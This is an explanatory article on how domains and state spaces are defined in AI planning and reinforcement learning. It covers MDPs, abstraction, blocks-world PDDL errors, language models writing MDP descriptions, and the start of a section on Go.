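# Domains and state spaces in AI: how the region an agent's problem covers is defined, and what happens when it is defined wrongly

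## What a domain and a state space are

In artificial intelligence, a state space is the set of all situations that a problem's description allows. A domain is the region over which someone has specified the problem: its states, the actions open to the agent (the program or machine that chooses actions), and the rules by which actions change states. Planning programs, which look for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and programs that learn from reward both need such a description before they can start. The description also limits what anyone can claim about the finished agent, because a proof that it acts well covers only the states described, and a good test score is evidence only about the states tested.

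A state may be the position and orientation of a robot, the arrangement of tiles in a puzzle, or the position and velocity of a helicopter. LaValle (2020) gives these examples in *State*, a page of his textbook on planning. He notes that most state spaces are much too large to write out, so planning programs usually represent them implicitly. Somebody still has to define the space, and that definition determines which situations the program can take into account.

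### A delivery robot and its decision problem

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a state, in its section *State Spaces*, as all the information necessary to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal holds. Another section of the same book, *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, applies this to a small robot called Rob. Rob moves around a ring of four places, which in clockwise order are the coffee shop, Sam's office, the laboratory and the mail room. Five features describe a state:

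- Rob's location (four values)
- whether Rob has coffee
- whether Sam wants coffee
- whether mail is waiting in the mail room
- whether Rob is carrying mail.

That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. Rob has six actions: move clockwise, move counterclockwise, pick up coffee, deliver coffee, pick up mail and deliver mail. Most have preconditions. For example, Rob can pick up coffee only when at the coffee shop and not already holding coffee.

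The transition model gives the result of each action in each state. In the book's first version, every result is certain, and one rule says that Rob keeps the coffee until delivering it. The book points out that, under this rule, Rob cannot drop, drink or lose the coffee, and nobody can steal it. A later section, *Decision Processes*, replaces certainty with probabilities, which allow for a failed pick-up, a spill, or a stranger who hands Rob a cup.

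A Markov decision process (MDP) puts these parts together with a reward. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes, writes it as a tuple:

⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩

S is the state space and A the action space. T is the transition model, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. The best attainable values, V∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

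V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

The sum runs over every s′ in S. In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Rob gets a reward of 10 for delivering coffee when Sam wants it and nothing otherwise, γ is 0.9, and picking up coffee succeeds with probability 0.8. In Sam's office with coffee, Rob delivers at once, so the value is 10. At the coffee shop with coffee, the office is one step away, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the coffee shop without coffee, a failed attempt leaves Rob in the same state, so the value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × V), which gives about 7.9. In the laboratory without coffee, two moves from the coffee shop, the value is about 6.4. A computer can find the values of all 64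 states by value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state until the values settle.

*Decision Processes* defines an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as any other policy in every state, meaning every member of S. Counting only actions whose preconditions hold, Rob has about 5 × 10²⁴ possible policies, and value iteration finds a best one without listing them all. None of these policies has an entry for a flat battery, because no state in S includes the battery. A neural network used as a policy will produce an action for almost any input, including situations outside S, but the definition of optimality does not cover its actions in those situations.

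So far Rob has always known the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. The definition adds a set O of possible observations and the probability η(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. In the laboratory, Rob may be unable to see whether mail is waiting. Rob can then keep a belief state, a probability for each of the 64 states. After action a and observation o, the new probability of s′ is proportional to η(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where b(s) is the old probability of s. Using belief states makes a good policy much harder to find, because the policy must cover a continuous space of 63 dimensions instead of a list of 64 states.

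### Two uses of the word "domain"

Planning researchers use "domain" for the predicates and actions that many problems share. Predicates are statements that can be true or false of objects, such as "this person wants coffee". A separate problem description names the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planning domain therefore has no single state space. The delivery domain yields 64 states when Sam is the only person in the office, and 32,768 when there are ten people, each of whom may or may not want coffee.

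In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, "domain" usually means an environment or a family of environments. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, from the same textbook as Rob, applies the word to a grid with six states and a game with 250. The agent starts out knowing only the sets of states and actions, and has to discover the transitions and rewards by acting.

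"Domain" also has an ordinary mathematical sense, the set of values a variable can take. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the word this way, so readers have to tell from context which sense is meant.

The ambiguity matters when someone reports that an agent "solves a domain". A planning researcher may mean that a program handles every problem expressible with a given set of predicates, while a reinforcement-learning researcher may mean that an agent scored well in one environment from familiar starting positions.

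### Described, reachable, trained and intended states

Even with the environment settled, "the states" can refer to four different sets.

The states that can be described are all the combinations the notation permits, and some may not correspond to any actual state. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives the example of a small grid world with five open cells, and labels its states with coordinates from a grid three wide and two high. The label (2, 1) is well formed, but that cell is closed to the agent, so the state does not exist.

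A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from a given start. Take the version of Rob's world in which the result of every action is certain, and assume that picking up the mail leaves none waiting. If Rob starts with empty hands, mail waiting and Sam wanting coffee, he can reach 48 of the 64 states. In the other 16, Rob has mail while more is waiting in the mail room. If he instead starts with empty hands, no mail waiting and Sam not wanting coffee, he can reach only 8 of the same 64.

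The states an agent meets in training are a smaller set again, and the agent's own behaviour shapes that set. Suau illustrates this with a corridor of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it holds the key. In training it always starts at position 2. Once it has learned to fetch the key and walk to the door, it always holds the key from position 3 onward, so it can rely on position alone there without losing any reward. Position 6 without the key is still in the state space, but training no longer produces it. If the agent is then started in that state, it tries to open the door.

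Suau ran experiments in three simple environments to test whether the learning rule affects this. Agents that learned from the raw value of each action failed away from their usual paths. Agents that learned from the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value at that point, coped with the change. How much a narrow training set harms an agent's performance therefore depends partly on the training method, at least in simple environments.

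The intended scope is the set of situations in which the designers mean the agent to work. For road vehicles, engineers write it down as an operational design domain. For Rob, it might include blocked corridors, a coffee shop that closes early, and a battery that runs low halfway through a round. The intended scope need not lie inside any of the other sets. Rob's five features cannot describe a low battery, so extra training on the 64 states cannot add it. More varied training could, however, cover a state that the notation includes but earlier training missed. A domain is misspecified when its states, actions or transition model differ from the intended scope in a way that matters to the task.

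### The Markov property and the missing variable

Bellman's equation works only if the current state contains enough. The requirement is the Markov property: given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. In symbols,

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ).

Rob's description loses this property if somebody deletes the feature "has coffee". Whether a delivery in Sam's office works would then depend on whether Rob had earlier stopped at the coffee shop, which the state no longer records. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which they merge two states that lead to different places. The same action from the merged state then reaches a given next state with probability 1 or 0, depending on the previous action, so no single transition probability can be correct for both histories.

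Leaving variables out of the state is often right, however. In the 250-state game, monsters appear at random on certain squares and damage the agent. The state includes the agent's two coordinates, whether it is damaged and where the prize is. It omits the monsters because seeing one now gives no information about where one will appear later. The test for including a variable is whether it helps predict future states and rewards.

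In *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (May 2026), Xu, Maasch and Gan calculate how much reward an agent can lose when its state wrongly omits a variable. In their example, a variable X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent has two actions. The first succeeds only if X is 0 and the second only if X is 1, and success gives a reward of 1. An agent that sees X picks the matching action every time and gets 1. An agent that does not see X gets 1 − p on average from the first action and p from the second, so the most it can average is the larger of the two.

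With p = 0.7, the agent that sees the variable averages 1 and the agent that does not averages 0.7. Rob would be in this position in front of two doors if exactly one were unlocked on each trip, and it were the second door on 70% of trips. Choosing at random does not help, because any mixture of the two doors averages 0.7 or less. More training does not help either, because "always take the second door" is the optimal policy for the problem as described, and an agent that has learned it will find its predictions of 70% success confirmed. The loss shows up only when someone compares this policy with one that uses the extra variable.

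Xu and colleagues show that omitting a necessary variable can lower the best attainable value, but not that the loss is always as large as in this example. Memory can sometimes make up for the loss. If the same door stayed unlocked all day, Rob would know after one failed attempt which door to use for the rest of the day, provided the state kept a record of the attempt. If X changes independently on every trip, no record of past trips will help. Frame stacking gives an agent a short memory by feeding it several recent observations at once. For Atari video games the usual number is four frames, enough to show which way an object is moving.

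### Why not include everything

Including every variable that might matter makes the state space grow exponentially. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so n of them give 2ⁿ. LaValle's *Problem Formulation* gives the example of a robot in France whose planning problem also records whether certain light bulbs are on in China. Thirty such bulbs would turn Rob's 64 states into about 69 billion. LaValle warns that irrelevant information can make a tractable problem intractable, but he also insists that the space must include everything relevant to the task.

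A large state space makes learning harder, as well as planning. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that an agent can learn to act nearly optimally in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions. When the states come from n binary variables, however, a polynomial in the number of states is exponential in n. Designers partly avoid this problem by writing rules for individual features instead of listing every state in a table. They can write in one line that most of Rob's actions leave Sam's wish for coffee unchanged, whereas a full table has to repeat that fact for every state.

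### Coarse and fine abstractions

State abstraction, a mapping that treats several detailed states as one, is the tool for choosing between 64 states and 69 billion. The simplest kind drops a variable. One abstraction is finer than another if it keeps every distinction the other makes and adds some. An abstraction that is too coarse merges states that require different actions, as with Rob's two doors, while one that is too fine leaves the agent with more states than it can learn about.

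Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also from May 2026, put the two costs into one bound. They consider an agent that trains from one set of starting states and then faces a test from another, possibly with no overlap. Let N be the number of abstract states and T the number of training steps. One term of their bound on the test loss shrinks as N grows, because a finer abstraction can represent the true problem more closely. Another term rises with N:

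(N − 1) / (T + N − 1)

This term reflects the chance that the test leads the agent into abstract states it never saw in training. With 10,000 training steps, the term is about 0.01 for 100 abstract states and about 0.5 for 10,000. The summed loss is high with very few or very many abstract states and lowest somewhere in between. The exact curve depends on the strong assumption that visits to abstract states in training and testing follow distributions drawn at random from a uniform prior. The formula is therefore not a reliable way to choose the number of abstract states in a real system.

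Their experiment shows the same pattern in a version of the children's game hot and cold. An agent moves on an endless grid towards a hidden goal, and after each move it learns only whether it got warmer or colder. The abstraction keeps the last k moves with their observations and discards the rest. Each step combines one of four moves with one of two observations, so the number of possible memories grows as 8ᵏ. The researchers built a policy from all histories that can arise within a fixed number of steps when the agent starts at most three steps from the goal, then tested it from 50 steps away. A memory of one or two steps did much worse than a memory of four, because it held too little information about the direction of the goal. Beyond four steps, mistakes increased again. The longer memories had started to correspond to particular places on the grid, so the test kept producing histories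 that were missing from the policy's table, and the agent moved at random whenever this happened.

The extra mistakes come from the difference between the states in training and the states in the test. A shortage of training data cannot explain them, because the policy came from enumeration rather than trial and error. However, the result depends on someone choosing a suitable abstraction, and Mustakim and Lehnert leave open how an agent should find one itself.

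Xu and colleagues found that neural networks can do worse with a state description that is ideal in theory. Their procedure takes a known graph of causes and effects and returns a minimal Markov state, meaning that removing any variable risks losing the Markov property or lowering the best attainable value. Networks given this state did worse than networks given a plain window of recent observations in three of four main settings. A method that let the network choose from the longer history did better than both, and better still when the minimal state was always among its inputs. The extra variables apparently helped the networks estimate values from limited data.

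The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Xu and colleagues measured performance on the same kind of process the agent had trained on, where a redundant variable can still provide useful information. Mustakim and Lehnert moved the agent to unfamiliar starting points, where each additional distinction makes it more likely to meet a state it never trained on. The right amount of detail in a state therefore depends on how far the intended scope extends beyond the training states, which the designer has to judge from outside the model.

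### The simulation lemma

Suppose the states are right but the transition model is slightly off, as any model estimated from data will be. The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh, bounds the damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set it out for two MDPs that share the same states, actions and discount factor, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward of any state. Let δ be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then, for any policy and any state, the values in the two MDPs differ by at most

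ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (2(1 − γ)²).

If the chance of a successful pick-up is 0.80 in Rob's model and 0.79 in reality, the probabilities of success and failure are each off by 0.01, and δ is 0.02. With exact rewards and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks much further ahead. The highest possible value is then 100 and the bound is 99, so it guarantees almost nothing.

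Part of that is slack in the original proof, which lets the two models drift apart by a fresh δ at every step, until they disagree about more than the whole of the probability. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two predictions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ/2 of it, and this leads to a smaller bound:

1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ/2))

For γ = 0.99, the bound is about 50 instead of 99. The paper also gives a pair of two-state MDPs that differ by exactly this amount, so no better bound is possible from the same information. An agent that computes the best policy for the inaccurate model and uses it in the true one loses at most twice the bound. In a long task, then, a one-point error in a probability can in the worst case cause a large loss, even when every state is correctly listed.

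The lemma compares two models over the same list of states and gives no bound for anything outside it. Mustakim and Lehnert extend it to infinite state spaces and weight errors by how often the agent visits each state. They also bound the loss from histories that training never reached, by assuming that the agent may lose everything there. Those histories are still part of the model, whereas Rob's model has no state for a flat battery, so it has no row of probabilities for one and no δ to measure.

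The lemma also doesn't measure the loss from a missing variable. Suppose that, in the two-door example, which door is unlocked varies independently from trip to trip. A model without that variable can still be perfectly accurate about the states it has, because it can correctly predict that the second door opens 70% of the time. Both ε and δ are then zero, and the lemma correctly puts the loss from model error at zero. But Rob earns 0.7, while a robot that could see which door was unlocked would earn 1.

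## A world of blocks: a domain written by hand

The blocks world is a planning domain in which a robot hand rearranges toy blocks on a table. The blocks are all the same size, the hand holds one at a time, and the usual task is to build a particular tower. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance, but note that it has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. A person writes the whole domain description, which fits on one page, so a reader can compare each line with a real table and work out what happens when a line is wrong.

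### From STRIPS to PDDL

The notation goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represent a robot's surroundings as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". They define each action by a precondition and two lists. The delete list contains statements that may stop being true, and the add list contains statements that become true. For pushing an object k from place m to place n, the definition is:

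- precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m
- delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m
- add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

To find a plan, STRIPS searches for an action that would bring the current description closer to the goal, then treats that action's precondition as the next goal. The robot does not move during this search. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish the operator, which changes the description, from the action routine, the program that moves the robot. A plan can be correct as a sequence of operators and still fail when the routines run.

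Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research concentrated for many years on this simple formulation, often using the representation they had developed for STRIPS. In 1998 a committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale University produced a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that different planning programs could compete on the same problems. The first International Planning Competition took place that year, with five contestants and no clear winner.

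In the *PDDL* manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) say they wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, its possible actions and their effects. They left out what they called advice, such as hints about which action to try for which goal, because each planning program needs different hints.

In PDDL, the shared predicates and actions usually go in a domain file, and the details of each problem go in a separate problem file. The course slides *Classic Blocks World* include a problem file with three blocks, where C starts on B, B on A, and A on the table. The goal is the reverse tower, with A on B and B on C. From the two files, a planner can produce a six-step plan: unstack C from B, put C down, unstack B from A, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A problem with fifty blocks would need a new problem file but no change to the domain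 file.

### The four actions

The planning competition of 2000 used a version of the domain called *4 Op-blocks world*, which has five predicates. A block can be on another block, on the table, in the hand, or clear, which means that nothing is on top of it. The hand can be empty. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; the hand is empty |
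| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |

A block in the hand does not count as clear, which stops the planner from stacking anything on it. Actions always succeed, so the file describes no outcome in which a block slips.

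The English words in the file are only labels. Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that predicates, apart from equality, have no intrinsic meaning. The starting state and the effects of the actions determine when "clear" is true of a block, so a planner would return the same plans if the author replaced the word with "green" throughout.

### Counting the states

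When the hand is empty, three blocks have 13 possible arrangements. All three can lie on the table (1 way), two can form a tower beside the third (6 ways), or all three can form a single tower (6 ways). Four blocks have 73 arrangements. *Planning Formalisms* (Torralba and Croitoru, 2018) lists the counts for up to 18 blocks, which have about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ arrangements.

The four-action domain also has states in which the hand holds a block. With three blocks, the hand can hold any one of them while the other two stand in any of their 3 arrangements, which adds 9 states for a total of 22. With four blocks, these states add 4 × 13 = 52, for a total of 125. The total depends on how the author divides up the actions. *State-Space Search* (Helmert, 2025) uses a version in which a single action moves a block from a tower to the table, no state has a block in the hand, and three blocks have 13 states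 in all.

The notation permits far more combinations than this. The lecture slides *The Forward State Space* (2019) count every way of marking each fact true or false, which gives 2 to the power n² + 3n + 1 for n blocks, or 2¹⁹ (524,288) for three. Only 22 of these are possible states; an impossible one might have A on B while B is on A. Starting from a possible state, the four actions never lead to an impossible one, but they can lead to any of the 22, because the hand can always take the towers apart and rebuild them.

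Some planners shrink the description before they start searching. Torralba and Croitoru explain how one of them, Fast Downward, looks for groups of facts in which exactly one fact is true in every reachable state, and replaces each group with a single variable. In the blocks world, each block is always in exactly one place. With three blocks, a block can be on the table, in the hand, or on one of the other two blocks, so one variable with four values can record its place. That leaves four yes-or-no facts, which record whether each block is clear and whether the hand is empty. The description then permits 4³ × 2⁴ = 1,024 combinations instead of 524,288.

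### A missing precondition

Suppose the domain file omits the condition that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up from the table. In the problem file, A and C are on the table, B is on A, and the goal is to have A on C. With the correct domain file, the shortest plan has four steps: unstack B from A, put B down, pick up A, and stack A on C. With the faulty file, the shortest plan has only two steps: pick up A and stack it on C.

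The short plan satisfies every rule in the faulty file. A is on the table and the hand is empty, so the hand may pick up A. The hand is then holding A and C is clear, so it may stack A on C, which achieves the goal. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always choose this one over the four-step plan that works. On a real table, the hand hits B if it comes down from above, but if it grips A from the side, it lifts both blocks and B may fall off.

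After the two steps, the description includes both "B is on A", which no action has removed, and "A is clear", which the stacking action has added. The program does not detect a contradiction because nothing in the file connects the two predicates. Even with only two blocks, if B starts on A, the hand can pick up A from underneath and stack it on B, which leaves each block on top of the other. The mistake is in the transition model, but it also changes which states are reachable.

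A grammar check of the file will miss this mistake, though it would catch the one in *Classic Blocks World*, where an effect of the stacking action uses a variable missing from the action's parameters, which PDDL forbids. A plan validator, which runs a plan step by step against the domain file, will accept the two-step plan because it uses the same faulty file. To catch the error automatically, someone has to write down another fact about blocks, for instance that A cannot be clear while B is on it.

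The 1998 manual allowed such a fact to be built in with an axiom, which could define a block as clear exactly when no block is on it. Actions were then not allowed to set "clear" themselves, so the two predicates could no longer disagree, although the axiom would not have restored the missing precondition. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, the 2000 competition left axioms, among other features, out of its version of the language.

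### What a description may leave unsaid

No one can write down everything about even a small table, so planning languages need rules about what an omission means. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact the problem file does not list as true at the start is false. This is the default in PDDL, and an author who wants to leave facts unknown has to declare a special requirement. Under this rule, the tower-reversing problem can list just five facts and omit the other fourteen, which are false.

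The drawback is that a planner cannot tell a forgotten fact from a false one. If the description of that problem doesn't list C as clear, none of the four actions applies in the starting state, and the planner reports that no plan exists. A related convention treats any object the description doesn't name as nonexistent. If it leaves out a coffee cup on the table, none of the 22 states includes the cup, and a plan may have the hand put a block down on it.

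The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, using the example of a person who looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove in logic that the call will succeed, they had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number. With n actions and m facts that can change, an author might need as many as m × n such premises.

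With three blocks, there are 18 possible actions (3 pick-ups, 3 put-downs, 6 stackings and 6 unstackings) and 16 facts, not counting a block being on itself, which makes 288 pairs of an action and a fact. The action changes the fact in 84 of these pairs. A purely logical description would also have to state that the fact stays the same in the other 204, though general rules could combine many of these statements.

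Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded their article, dealt with this by a convention: whoever writes an action lists only the relations it affects, and the program carries all the others over to the next state. Cordell Green's earlier system needed an explicit rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and it might have to prove this again after every move. PDDL kept the STRIPS convention.

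The convention requires a complete list of effects, because leaving out an effect amounts to saying that it did not happen. Some effects are easy to miss. Fikes and Nilsson point out that when the robot goes somewhere, the program must delete the record of which way the robot was facing, even if the action's parameters do not mention direction. If the description includes "box 1 is next to box 2", the program must also delete that statement when either box moves.

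McCarthy's qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. His example is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, but people can always think of something else that might prevent the crossing. In the blocks world, a block may be glued to the table, too heavy or too slippery, or the hand may have lost power. PDDL treats the list of preconditions as complete, so an action is possible whenever the listed preconditions hold. Ghallab and colleagues provided an option for actions whose preconditions the domain's author does not fully know. The planner may then use such an action only as a step in a larger procedure that the author has written, where the preconditions are sure to hold.

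The forgotten "clear" is easier to repair than the glue, because the file already has a predicate for it. For the glue, the author would first have to think of it and add a new predicate. A robot can also watch what happens and replan when something goes wrong, which Torralba and Croitoru recommend for problems in which failures are easy to repair. If the hand drops B and it lands flat on the table, the planner can start again from there, because the result is one of the 22 states. But if B ends up leaning against C, no state in the file matches the camera image.

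### Dreyfus's objection

In the 1970s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that success in such small worlds does not carry over to ordinary life. He mainly criticized research at MIT on "micro-worlds". The best-known micro-world program was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which held typed conversations about simulated blocks. Researchers hoped to extend and combine such programs until they covered everyday understanding.

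Dreyfus held that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world, because its designer has decided what matters before the program starts. The blocks file omits the blocks' colour, weight and owner because its author knew that they make no difference to building towers. In everyday life, people decide what matters against a background of skills, purposes and shared habits, which they have never written down and perhaps could not. Somebody clearing a kitchen table before dinner has to make these decisions all the time. Joining many micro-worlds adds facts without adding the ability to decide which of them matter.

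Defenders of the blocks world reply that it was meant to isolate one difficulty at a time. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the work at MIT, wrote that almost every statement about a micro-world would be false if made about the real world. Gupta and Nau (1992) say the domain is popular because it appears to capture several of the relevant difficulties of planning.

One such difficulty is that goals can interfere with each other. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If a planner puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up buried under both. The planner has to interleave the work on the two goals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, and it showed that a program cannot always finish one goal before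 turning to the next.

Finding a plan in this domain is easy. The hand can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case. In *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), Slaney and Thiébaux supplied methods for generating random test problems, studied which problems are hard, and gave specialised algorithms to compare general planners against. They defend artificial domains as a basis for mathematical theorems and systematic experiments.

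This is a good defence of the blocks world as an experiment, but it does not answer Dreyfus's main point. We can learn something about search from a planner that handles ten thousand blocks, but the planner could start searching only because somebody had already chosen five suitable predicates.

### Language models that write domains

Language models can now make that choice, and they have a great deal of written everyday knowledge to draw on. *Text2World*, a 2025 benchmark by Mengkang Hu and colleagues, tests how well they turn an ordinary-language description of a domain into a PDDL domain file. It scores whether the file is well formed and how closely its predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects match those of a reference file. The comparison with a reference matters because a blocks file without the "clear" precondition is still well formed and would lose marks only for its preconditions.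 Reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning did best, though the researchers judged even the best model of the time to be limited at this task.

Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, had language models write reinforcement-learning problems for simulated robots. Here the simulator supplies the physics, so the model does not have to state what happens when one object rests on another. It has to choose the states, actions and rewards, and the conditions that end an attempt. Their system, ARPG, divides this work among several agents, each of them a language model with its own instructions:

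1. One agent extracts quantities such as time limits from the task description, while another summarises what the robot's joints and motors can do.
2. An objective agent specifies what the robot should achieve.
3. A variable agent chooses the state variables and decision variables that the objective requires.
4. A constraint agent adds the limits on actions and changes of state.
5. A modelling agent turns all this into mathematics.
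6. A final agent assembles the states, actions and rewards into a complete MDP.

The order matters because each choice limits the later ones. For example, if a humanoid robot has to walk forward without falling, the objective includes staying upright. The state therefore needs the body's height and tilt, and the attempt has to end when the body drops below some height. Each agent also rates its confidence in its own work. When the rating is low, an error-correction agent uses a checklist and sends the work back with a diagnosis, while the earlier steps stay fixed. Other agents then write the simulator code and train a policy, which runs without any language model.

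The researchers tried five tasks, with ten runs of each. CartPole is the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk forward, and in Humanoid, a two-legged robot does the same. In Reach, a robot arm moves to a target position, and in Lift, it grasps an object and raises it. ARPG used the model GPT-5.2. The comparisons included GPT-5.2 revising its code from error messages for up to five rounds, and two commercial coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each cell below gives the number of runs in which the code executed, followed by the number in which the trained policy met the task's standard.

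| Task | ARPG | Claude Code | Codex | GPT-5.2 with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 6 / 6 | 10 / 10 |
| Ant | 9 / 9 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| Humanoid | 7 / 4 | 9 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Reach | 9 / 9 | 10 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 6 / 0 |
| Lift | 9 / 4 | 9 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 0 |

On the four harder tasks, Claude Code produced running code in 37 of 40 runs and a successful policy in 3. ARPG produced running code in 34 runs, and 26 of those ended in a successful policy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 never produced running code when they had to write everything in a single attempt.

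The researchers also had ARPG's agents work in parallel instead of in sequence, with error correction still on. The code still ran in most cases, but none of the 20 runs on Reach and Lift produced a successful policy. Working in sequence therefore seems to account for much of the advantage. Je-Gal and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which is weaker evidence. They assume that ARPG corrects at least one part of the description better than a rival and does no worse on the rest, and conclude that it is more likely to get the whole description right.

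### Code that runs and a problem that cannot be learned

Je-Gal and colleagues examined some of the descriptions behind the failures. In one, which Codex wrote for the Ant task, the state and the reward use different coordinates. The state gives the robot's velocity in the body frame, a set of axes that turns with the robot. The reward is for velocity in the world frame, along a fixed axis X. ("Frame" here has nothing to do with the frame problem.)

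Suppose the robot walks at 1 metre per second in whatever direction it faces. Its forward velocity in the body frame is always 1. Its velocity along X is 1 when it faces along the axis, 0 when it faces sideways, and −1 when it faces backwards. The conversion depends on the heading ψ:

velocity along X = forward velocity × cos ψ − sideways velocity × sin ψ

The description did not specify this conversion. If the code puts the body-frame velocity into the reward formula, a robot that has turned round earns the full forward reward for walking the wrong way. If the code calculates the reward correctly but the policy does not receive the heading, two situations that give the policy the same input earn different rewards. The state then lacks a variable it needs, as Rob's did in front of the two doors. The simulator raises no error in either case, because both velocities are ordinary numbers.

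Other descriptions discouraged the robot from learning to move. One reward that Claude Code wrote for the Ant task multiplied forward speed by a score for heading and another for uprightness. A beginner that scored 0.3 on each would receive 9% of the reward for moving, and the formula also penalized bouncing, sideways movement and low posture. In several descriptions of the Lift task, the robot earned nothing for raising the object until a yes-or-no test registered a grasp. Codex's description of the Humanoid task ended the attempt whenever any body part except the feet touched something with more than 10 newtons of force, so a robot that put out a hand to steady itself could lose the chance to recover.

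These failures show that training did not work with the researchers' procedure, not that no agent could ever learn the task. The judgement of whether a description was sound is also partly subjective, because one researcher made it, though without knowing which system had written the description. Any description that led to a successful policy passed automatically. By that measure, Codex produced a sound description of the Humanoid task in 1 run out of 10, and in 7 out of 10 when the researchers gave it a shorter and vaguer task description. They suggest that the details in the long version may have distracted it. With ten runs per task, small differences mean little, and the scores apply only to these models. Je-Gal and colleagues expect that better models will need fewer separate agents.

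In 50 further runs on Humanoid, the error-correction agent stepped in 60 times and checked seven items each time. It repaired 130 faults but left 74 in place and introduced 30 new ones. In the runs with the vague task description, most corrections concerned the objective and the choice of variables. The limits on the robot's movements needed fewer corrections, probably because an agent can read many of them from the robot's file.

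## Go: a complete domain in which strong programs still lose

Like the blocks file, the rules of Go fit on a page, but they describe the whole game. Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 board, or passing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score counts their stones and surrounded territory, White receives a fixed number of extra points, the komi, for moving second, and the higher score wins.

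In Go, every move has a definite result and both players see the whole board, so a variable the designer forgot cannot explain why a program loses badly. Programs have beaten the best professionals since 2016, but since 2022 researchers have repeatedly beaten such programs with other programs that lose to amateurs.

### What the stones leave out

The stones on the board are almost a complete state. Suppose Black captures a single white stone, and the capturing stone has only one liberty, the point where the white stone stood. If White captured it by playing there, the earlier position would return, and the players could repeat the exchange forever. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture. White's legal moves can therefore depend on the previous move as well as the current stones, so the stones alone lack the Markov property.

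Most rule sets also have a superko rule, which forbids a return to any earlier position. A full state then has to include the earlier positions, or at least a list of the moves they rule out. It also needs the komi, whose turn it is, and whether the last move was a pass.

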